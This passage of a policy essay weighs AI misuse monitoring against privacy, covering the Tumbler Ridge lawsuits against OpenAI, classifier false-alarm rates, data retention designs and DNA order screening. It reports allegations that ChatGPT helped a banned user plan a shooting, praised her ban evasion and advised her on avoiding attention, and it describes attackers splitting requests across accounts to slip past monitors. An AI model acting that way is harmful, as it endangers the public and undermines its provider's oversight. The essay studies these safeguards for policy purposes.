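O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company's automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned her but did not tell the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a report at the time. The families and others now suing OpenAI allege that executives reviewed the flag and declined to warn the authorities.

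After the ban, she opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes what the plaintiffs say happened between the ban and the shooting. She asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns, which ChatGPT treated as routine. It wrote scenes that closely resembled the later attack, congratulated her on getting around the ban and told her how to avoid attention. These are allegations, though the court documents quote the conversations directly. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its users' First Amendment right to receive information and ideas.

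Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. O’Leary promised them a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated system. The company had already loosened its criteria for reporting people, and under the new criteria it would have reported the June 2025 account. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. According to DW, the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

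The *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), a bill the federal government introduced in June, also covers chatbots. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to disclose any criteria they have for notifying the police and how often they had done so. The sections on chatbots would not require companies to report anyone, and another provision is headed "Proactive search of content not required".

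In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks existing offences and the new bill would be enough (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety*). In early December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected it to be amended (2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

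The software found her in June 2025 and a person read what she had written, so the case does not show that AI companies need to watch their users more closely, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI's bar for reporting her was too high by its own later standard, and it failed to enforce its ban. If the allegations are true, the worst failure was that ChatGPT kept helping her. A model can refuse to help plan a shooting without reducing its users' privacy.

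Nobody can know whether a report would have saved anyone. The local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have recognised the danger at once or just filed the report.

The incentives now favour reporting more people. OpenAI faces more than thirty complaints, a province's lawsuit and much public anger over one person it did not report. Someone it wrongly reports may get a frightening visit from the police but will probably never sue. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned chats and might call the police, Al-Sibai found people "incensed", but that anger harmed the company far less than the shooting has.

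The Canadian bill could add to the pressure without requiring any reports. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that a new commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. An Epoch Times opinion article on *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that unclear duties and fines based on worldwide revenue will make companies monitor and disclose more than they need to. That seems likely, though the duty to publish the number of reports would at least let Canadians see it happening.

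### Why most alarms are false

Looser criteria catch more of the people who mean what they write, but also many more who don't. Suppose an AI provider has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and about 1 million innocent people. Only about one flag in 10,000 is correct, even though the classifier is very accurate, because so few users are attackers.

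The provider can improve on this by adding a slower, more careful review. Suppose this review keeps 95 per cent of the real attackers and clears 99 per cent of the innocent people. The provider can also screen fewer users. Suppose only a million users ever ask for advanced help in a dangerous field, and 80 of the 100 attackers are among them.

| Design | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
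|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for all users | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Classifier and review for all users | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier for the million users only | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Classifier and review for the million users only | 75 | 10 | 88% |

With both improvements, most of the people the provider flags are planning something, and it leaves 999 million users alone. But it misses 25 attackers instead of one. Many people would accept that for a crime that kills a few people. They might not if any one of the 25 could release a pandemic, and the provider would then need other defences to stop those attackers.

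The table makes the last three designs look more accurate than they would be, because it assumes that innocent people are equally easy to clear at every stage. A classifier wrongly flags mostly novelists, virologists, historians and teenagers with a dark sense of humour, and their chats look suspicious to a reviewer too. If the review cleared only 90 per cent of them, the second design would leave 100,000 innocent people flagged, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Error rates would also be higher among a million users who all ask about dangerous subjects.

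An error rate of 0.1 per cent is plausible. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version of its classifiers blocked about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, presumably almost all of it harmless. That system runs a check that uses little computation on every exchange, and one that uses more on exchanges that look suspicious. But at one false flag per thousand requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would still produce a million false flags a day.

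The harm done by false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. If software wrongly refuses a million requests, that is a nuisance, but most of those users can rephrase the question. Having employees review a million chats, at ten minutes each, would take about 80 people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but strangers would be reading a million people's private conversations. A million police visits would be intolerable, and some would end badly. A provider can therefore let software refuse requests on weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before a person reads a chat, and stronger evidence still before anyone calls the police.

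### What governments can obtain

The authorities can obtain a stored conversation even if the provider never reports it. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect bank records or the telephone numbers people dial, because people have given that information to a company. Taken literally, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would also leave everything people type into a chatbot unprotected.

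Courts have narrowed the rule that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect information people share with a company. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the police need a warrant to read emails stored with a provider, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to extend the rule to phone location records. Chatbot conversations are at least as revealing as emails, which is a good argument for requiring a warrant to read them too. The government could respond that an email company only carries messages to other people, while an AI company's own system receives the message and replies to it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the police need a warrant to read chatbot conversations.

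Even a firm warrant rule would not cover a provider that volunteers information. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If a law ordered the search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and require a warrant. American law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. A law that made every AI provider scan for biological threats might therefore be easier to challenge than the voluntary scanning that already happens, although it could include safeguards that a company's policy lacks.

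Private lawsuits can expose conversations too. In 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stood for several months. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their chats.

American agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not pass it. The large AI companies don't offer their users' chats for sale, but other software can copy those chats. In late 2025 security researchers found that a free browser extension with millions of users had been collecting those users' chatbot conversations and passing them to a data company.

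Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the government's inability to make sense of all the material it collected used to protect people. Ball worked on the 2013 reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. The agency had spent billions of dollars on mass collection, and the success it could show Congress was finding a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Language models remove the old limit because they can read and connect such records cheaply. False alarms remain a problem, but a government that mainly wanted to intimidate its critics might not mind them.

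Human oversight may help less than it seems to. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and military targeting in countries from the United States to China. They found that, in democracies as well as autocracies, officials reused data for new purposes and users who ignored the rules could make human oversight meaningless. An AI company's reviewers could fail in the same way if they had thousands of flags to clear and knew which kind of mistake would make the news.

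Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires and must not keep it longer than necessary. The EU's highest court has repeatedly struck down laws that made telecoms companies store everyone's communications records in case the police wanted them later. The court allows general retention only for a limited time, under independent review, when a state faces a serious threat to national security.

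The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, but it requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How far that duty extends to chatbots is debatable. This approach seems better than the American one because it limits monitoring and makes reporting a legal duty with a stated threshold, which users can read and courts can interpret.

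### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The gap in American law over purchased data became the subject of a public fight in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI contractors to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that limiting the military to lawful uses was not enough of a safeguard, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon answered that it did not intend to conduct illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

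Anthropic refused to give in by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. After heavy criticism, it added wording against deliberately surveilling Americans, including with purchased data. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

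The Pentagon had a point that elected legislators should set the limits on surveillance. A company can later permit a use it now forbids. But Congress had not closed the gap in the law, so a contract clause was one of the few obstacles left, and the government tried to punish the company for insisting on it. The dispute also matters for misuse monitoring, because users can rely on a provider's promises about their conversations only to the extent that the provider can resist a customer or government with that much power over it.

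### Zero data retention and misuse spread over many requests

The surest way to keep conversations from the police, litigants and thieves is not to store them. Under zero data retention, a provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens and refuse dangerous requests. But it cannot review earlier exchanges, so it may miss an attacker who splits a project into dozens of harmless-looking questions, spreads them over several weeks and accounts, and combines the answers.

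That was Anthropic's reason for ending zero data retention on its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days on every platform. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests from accounts set to retain nothing if the model required retention. Many banks, hospitals and law firms found the policy hard to accept because they have strict duties of confidentiality.

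Competition soon led Anthropic to relax its data retention requirement. On 19 August, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention to eligible business customers, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that two weeks later Anthropic offered eligible enterprise customers zero data retention until its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready.

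Both companies' designs separate the storage of conversations from the search for misuse:

1. The customer's conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that would keep them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. Anthropic's examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological weapons work and of stolen passwords.
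3. If they find something, they send out a warning. Under OpenAI's design, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains, the company receives a narrowly defined signal without the text behind it. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes a good case for the second arrangement when the threat is a rogue employee or a hacker with a stolen password, because a bank wants to catch both. The arrangement works badly when the customer is the culprit. Aum Shinrikyo ran its own companies, and a warning sent to one of them would have alerted the cult that it needed to be more careful. OpenAI's signal would still reach OpenAI, but someone would have to decide what to do about a warning without being able to read what it was based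 on.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review the content that its classifiers flag. This resembles a targeted search warrant, except that OpenAI authorizes the search itself. The notice protects honest customers. It also gives dishonest ones time to leave, but if they do, OpenAI is no longer serving them.

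Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how much misuse its system catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Until the companies publish such results, outsiders can't tell how much safety the private designs give up compared with keeping everything for 30 days. Still, two competitors concluded within a few months that they could look for patterns across conversations without storing readable text, which weakens the claim that effective monitoring requires a central archive.

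So far, organisations get most of the benefit. The 30-day rule also applied to consumer plans, but someone who pays $20 a month cannot have Anthropic keep the logs in a private cloud account. A bank's merger plans may therefore be better protected than the health questions its employees ask on consumer plans.

### Other ways to read less

To protect ordinary users, a provider could keep only the text its classifiers flag and delete the rest. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent conversations, the provider would delete the other 99.9 per cent at once. To catch harmful projects spread over many conversations, it could keep a running risk score for each account without the words that produced it, and start storing text only when the score passed a threshold. The score would itself be sensitive. Because nobody could check it against the deleted text, it could justify a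 closer look at the account but not a ban or a police report.

Aggregate analysis protects privacy further by showing patterns across many conversations rather than what individuals ask. Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without names or other private details, groups the summaries by subject and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. The method can reveal a new kind of fraud or a network of spam accounts, but it misses a lone attacker, whose conversations form too small a group to be shown. To act on a suspicious group, safety staff need a way to trace it to accounts, which removes some of the privacy protection.

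Checks on the user's own device would keep harmless text away from the provider. The best-known attempt at this kind of checking was Apple's 2021 plan to have iPhones compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them, and to alert the company only after about 30 matches. Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless images that produced false matches, and critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Recognising a plot in free text is much harder than matching known pictures, and an attacker who controls the device can try to disable the check.

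A careful attacker can also avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model, so monitoring is most useful while hosted models are well ahead of open ones. If Alexander is right that open models trail by six to twelve months, monitoring mainly delays capable attackers. It will still catch careless ones, and Van Rootselaar's first account shows that dangerous people can be careless.

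## Screening DNA orders

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids a provider's monitoring, but to make a virus they still need physical material, and they usually have to buy some of it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check an order without knowing anything about the buyer's conversations with the model.

### From a file to a molecule

A genome on a computer is a string of letters, and somebody has to build the molecule before a cell can use it. Most laboratories leave this step, called synthesis, to specialised companies. A researcher uploads a sequence, pays online and receives the DNA by post. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse, because it turns a digital sequence into genetic material.

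People worried about the misuse of synthetic DNA before language models existed. Scientists used synthetic DNA to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2006 a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Suppliers began to screen orders in the late 2000s. Some of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which set common standards so that a customer refused by one member could not buy from another.

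Screening DNA orders does not block every way of making a dangerous pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on new American rules, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who points out that some ways of altering a pathogen don't require DNA made from scratch. Gronvall supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

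### What a supplier checks

A supplier that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. Software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier verifies the customer's identity, as under any know-your-customer rule. For DNA from some regulated organisms, the British guidance also tells suppliers to ask for proof that the customer may legally have it, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains.
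3. If the sequence or the customer raises a flag, a trained person reviews the order and may ask what it is for. The supplier then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

Most flagged orders have an innocent explanation. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine developers need pieces of the pathogens they are trying to stop. A legitimate customer can usually prove that an order is innocent, because an employer can confirm the project and the reviewer can check a licence. Someone whose conversation with a chatbot looks suspicious has no comparable way to prove it was innocent.

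Like the gun dealers' records that one of Leong's commenters preferred to mass surveillance, screening works by limiting access to the means.

### Checking an order without revealing it

An order can be a trade secret, since it may contain a company's next drug. The list of hazards is sensitive too, because a complete list would be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free system that a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, compares the two without showing either to the other side:

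1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random number that only the software knows.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server holds one share of a secret key, applies its share to the pieces and sends them back.
3. The software combines the replies and removes the disguise. It now has a fingerprint of each piece, which nobody could have produced without the servers' help.
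4. It sends the fingerprints to a database that contains only the fingerprints of known hazards, made with the same key. The database replies whether any of them match.

The second and third steps depend on a property of powers. Let *h* be a number that stands for one piece of DNA, and let *r* be the random number. Suppose that two servers hold shares *a* and *b* of the key *k*, where *a* + *b* = *k*. The software sends *h*^*r*. The servers return *h*^(*ra*) and *h*^(*rb*), and multiplying these gives *h*^(*rk*). Since the software knows *r*, it can undo that part and obtain the fingerprint, *h*^*k*. The servers never see *h*, and the software never learns *k*. (The real system has more servers and uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out *k* from the fingerprint.)

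Someone who stole the database would have only fingerprints, not sequences. To test a guess, they would need the servers, which can limit the number of requests. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed pathogen can present a certificate so that the system does not block its order.

The design hides a customer's DNA sequence from the screening service but not from the supplier, which has to read the sequence to make the DNA. It protects privacy most when a laboratory makes its own DNA, because then no outsider needs to see the sequence.

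SecureDNA screens orders in close to real time. Its developers tested it on 67 million base pairs, the units of DNA, which suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had synthesised. Ordinary orders are a good test of speed and false alarms, but they contain too few real threats to tell us much about how many the system would miss. An independent audit, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found some weaknesses in the engineering and proposed fixes. SecureDNA can check only the orders that suppliers send to it, which is a more basic limit, so its developers want the law to make screening universal.

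### Desktop machines and AI-designed sequences

Desktop synthesisers let a laboratory print DNA itself, so no supplier reviews the sequence. New American rules address this by requiring the machines to block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Colour photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes are a familiar precedent for building screening into DNA synthesisers. A photocopier can store its own list of banknotes, but a synthesiser has to check sequences with an outside service, because biologists keep discovering new threats and someone could extract a list of hazards stored in every machine. Its owner loses some control over a machine they have paid for, and without a design like SecureDNA's would also lose the secrecy of their work. According to 王, Gronvall worries about the many machines already in use. The rules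 encourage but do not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

AI tools for designing proteins create a different problem for screening that compares orders with known hazards. They can propose new versions of a natural protein whose sequences look quite different from the original, but which might still work in much the same way. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early version of a study published in *Science* in 2025, tested whether existing screening software would recognise such versions of proteins of concern. Some of the programs could not do so reliably. The researchers worked with the software's maintainers to write and install patches, after which the programs detected an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

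The researchers used computers to estimate which versions were likely to work and did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 per cent would have been dangerous. They also kept the most sensitive details out of the published paper and let qualified applicants request them from a biosecurity organisation. This slightly restricted the freedom to publish, but other scientists could still examine the work.

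The episode is encouraging because the repair came before any known attack. It also means that a law should not set a permanent list of sequences. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that future systems must predict what a sequence would do, not only what it resembles. That could make privacy harder to preserve, because a program that predicts function normally has to read the sequence. Suppliers could run such a program on their own computers, but its developers might not want to give it to every supplier in the world.

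AI tools could also mark the proteins they design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking a designed protein without harming its function. A supplier could use the watermark as evidence of where a design came from. But a missing watermark would be weak evidence that a protein wasn't designed by AI, as long as only some tools added one.

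### What forecasters expect from screening

The best-known attempt to estimate how much screening helps is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting all kinds of events, for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

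The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4 per cent if models had those abilities but governments made DNA screening mandatory and developers kept their models on their own servers, with safeguards that are hard to get around. The ten-year figures below assume the yearly risk stays the same.

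| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| With the new AI abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the abilities, mandatory screening and protected models | 0.4% | 4% |

If these estimates are right, two measures that involve no mass surveillance would together remove more than 90 per cent of the risk that AI adds. But the last row gives only their combined effect, not the effect of screening alone. It also assumes that models stay protected, though capable open-weight models are already in circulation.

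Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, before the institute had published the study, so the 1.5 per cent scenario is no longer a distant prospect. The test may not measure the right thing, however, since AI helped the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial so little.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted that trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, and the estimates moved much closer together. Participants also thought the risk of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, so they evidently regard laboratory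 skill as only one of the obstacles.

These numbers are informed opinions. Nobody can calculate the risk from past cases, since there is no record of a deliberate epidemic on this scale. Ten years without one would do little to narrow the estimate, since the chance of that is about 97 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. The study is therefore more useful for comparing measures than for estimating the exact risk. Even the comparison depends on experts' judgement, because no one has run a trial in which some countries screen and others don't.

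The forecasts use a threshold of 100,000 deaths, but Bostrom's definition of devastation requires about 12,000 times as many. An attacker able to cause a civilisation-ending pandemic might be better at getting past a supplier's checks than the typical attacker the forecasters had in mind. If so, screening would reduce the worst risks by less than the table suggests.

### The law in late 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three policies: voluntary guidance, which Britain now has; conditions on public research funding, which the United States now has; and a legal duty on the whole market, which the European Union is considering.

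The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA or desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a minimum length with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

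Under the previous framework (2024), the government mostly relied on suppliers to confirm their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now test the screening services and suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do the work.

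The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers. NTI is less optimistic about suppliers that sell only to private customers, because they would bear the cost of screening and gain nothing from it. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress's approval.

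Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January, and its House counterpart is H.R. 10197. The Senate bill would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits. PolicyRisk's summary of the same name lists fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

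Support for such a law is unusually broad. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for one, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

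Britain published guidance in October 2024 for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA there, but compliance is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a legal duty to verify that customers are legitimate and to report some of them to the authorities.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the duties would also cover desktop synthesisers. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins, who expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The ministers' position described in ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I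 directive* concerns a companion law on genetically modified microbes, so it did not settle the screening rules. Until the EU acts, national laws vary. France, for example, includes synthetic DNA in its controls on dangerous organisms but has not told suppliers how to screen, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

No binding global standard for screening exists, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen orders. American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to follow those rules to keep them. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

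### What customers and researchers give up

Screening threatens commercial confidentiality mainly through the records suppliers must keep. SecureDNA can hide an order from the screening service, but a supplier that must keep records for eight years still holds an archive that thieves and rival companies would want. The archive might also help investigators trace an engineered virus to its source. Suppliers could encrypt it and open individual records only with a court order, which would preserve most of that benefit.

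Screening doesn't forbid any experiment or publication, so it interferes with research much less than a ban on studying certain subjects would. But it causes delay and paperwork, and 王 reports that Esvelt expects a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers. Because a whole institution can lose its funding over one person's mistake, some universities will probably discourage legitimate work that is likely to be flagged.

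Scientists also have difficulty contesting a refusal because the hazard list is secret. They may not be able to tell whether the software has confused a harmless gene with a dangerous one. Suppliers cannot publish the list, but an independent reviewer with access to it could decide appeals by a set deadline.

Screening is hardest on customers the supplier doesn't recognise. A famous university is easy to verify, but a new company, a community laboratory or a hospital in a poor country may struggle to produce documents that a foreign supplier trusts. Mistrust between the United States and China makes this harder. After federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals, some people demanded tighter rules for Chinese suppliers in particular. A shared international credential for laboratories would reduce the problem, as long as its issuer didn't exclude people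 because of their nationality.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets three goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble. Small suppliers also need protection, because large ones can afford compliance more easily and may welcome rules that keep competitors out. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) replies that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. It cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. If an attack were only a third as likely as the analysts assumed, the benefit would fall to about £1.20.

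### Compared with monitoring AI users

These drawbacks are real but much smaller than those of reading everyone's conversations with AI. More than a billion people use AI, while synthetic DNA is a specialised product. Even a million customers would be less than a thousandth of that number. A DNA sequence also reveals almost nothing about the customer's politics, marriage or state of mind, although a sequence taken from a patient for a medical order may contain personal genetic information. When the software flags a harmless order by mistake, the delivery is usually just late.

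However, screening only protects against threats that involve ordering DNA. It would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and it would not stop a cyberattack. Nor does it address loss of control in general, although an AI system that tried to order DNA on its own would face the same identity check as a person. Safeguards on hosted models are still useful against these other threats, and they can block a dangerous request without anyone reading it.

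The proportionality test clearly favours screening DNA orders first as a defence against engineered pandemics, the danger people most often cite to justify mass surveillance. A government that wanted to read private conversations to prevent such a pandemic would have to explain why screening was not enough. In late 2026, the US, the UK and the EU would find that hard to do, because none of them yet requires every DNA supplier to screen orders.

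## Defences that do not require watching people

Chip rules, chat monitoring and DNA screening all try to keep dangerous tools away from attackers or to notice attackers before they act. A society can also prepare so that the attacks that get through do little harm. If someone releases a virus in a railway station, good ventilation removes much of it from the air, whoever released it. This is the best answer to the claim that no design can avoid trading liberty for safety, because if attacks mostly fail, it matters less whether anyone detects the intention behind them.

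Containing an outbreak before it becomes a pandemic reduces the yearly risk as much as having the police prevent the attempt. Suppose DNA screening stopped 90 per cent of attempts, and public health measures contained 90 per cent of the outbreaks caused by the rest. Only one attempt in a hundred would then become a pandemic. In the example of a million capable people, that would cut the yearly risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent without any surveillance of the population. These percentages are invented, and real defences may be much less effective.

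### Armouring the sheep

Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration favours defences of this kind. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. He wants more technology that will "armor the sheep" and less that will "hunt down all the wolves".

Finding and stopping dangerous people or machines requires somebody who can see everyone and has the power to act. Buterin doubts that this would work in a world with several great powers, because no state could watch the whole planet and any state that tried would alarm the others. He also thinks a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. An AI would gain much less from taking over a local defence, such as a school's air filters.

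Buterin does not expect defences to be perfect. He argues that an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. The risk of partial failure would not deter someone who only wants to kill, so against such people the defences have to stop the disease.

### Ventilation and filters

*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) explains that buildings are a good place to start because the most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air and people spend about 90 per cent of their time indoors. Cleaning indoor air works against pathogens nobody has identified, and it can protect people before anyone knows an outbreak has begun. It also doesn't reveal to attackers which pathogens the authorities fear most.

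Engineers compare methods of cleaning indoor air by their equivalent air changes per hour. A method provides eight of these if it lowers the live virus in a room as much as eight roomfuls of clean air an hour would. If the air is well mixed and an infected person keeps breathing out virus, raising the rate from two to eight cuts the amount others inhale to about a quarter. Infections fall by a similar factor when the dose is low, but someone who would have inhaled many times the infectious dose may still fall ill.

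Opening windows can greatly increase ventilation. Lerner and colleagues cite a study of eight hospitals in which opening windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the usual mechanical standard for high-risk hospital areas. During a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, better classroom ventilation reduced infections among close contacts by 97 per cent. But heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive in most climates, people disagree about the temperature, and many modern offices have windows that do not open.

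Filters avoid some of these problems. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter captures at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, and in one laboratory experiment, seven air changes removed almost all the coronavirus particles from a chamber in about 35 minutes.

Evidence from occupied buildings is much less encouraging. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes a randomised trial, published in July 2026, with 1,158 residents of 91 English care homes. Forty-seven homes received portable HEPA filters for bedrooms and communal areas and were asked to run them day and night for one winter. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness. The researchers estimate that England's care homes could save £30 million a year by not buying them.

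Joseph Allen, a Harvard scientist quoted in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, objects that it is unclear from the study how often the filters were on. Bristol reports high compliance, but research staff did not visit the homes and nobody measured the air. The filters may have cleaned the air too slowly, or residents may have caught infections by touch, so the trial does not settle whether stronger systems would work. It shows that a filter's laboratory performance is a poor guide to how many infections it will prevent. Two earlier reviews of filters in private homes and offices reached similar conclusions.

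### Ultraviolet light

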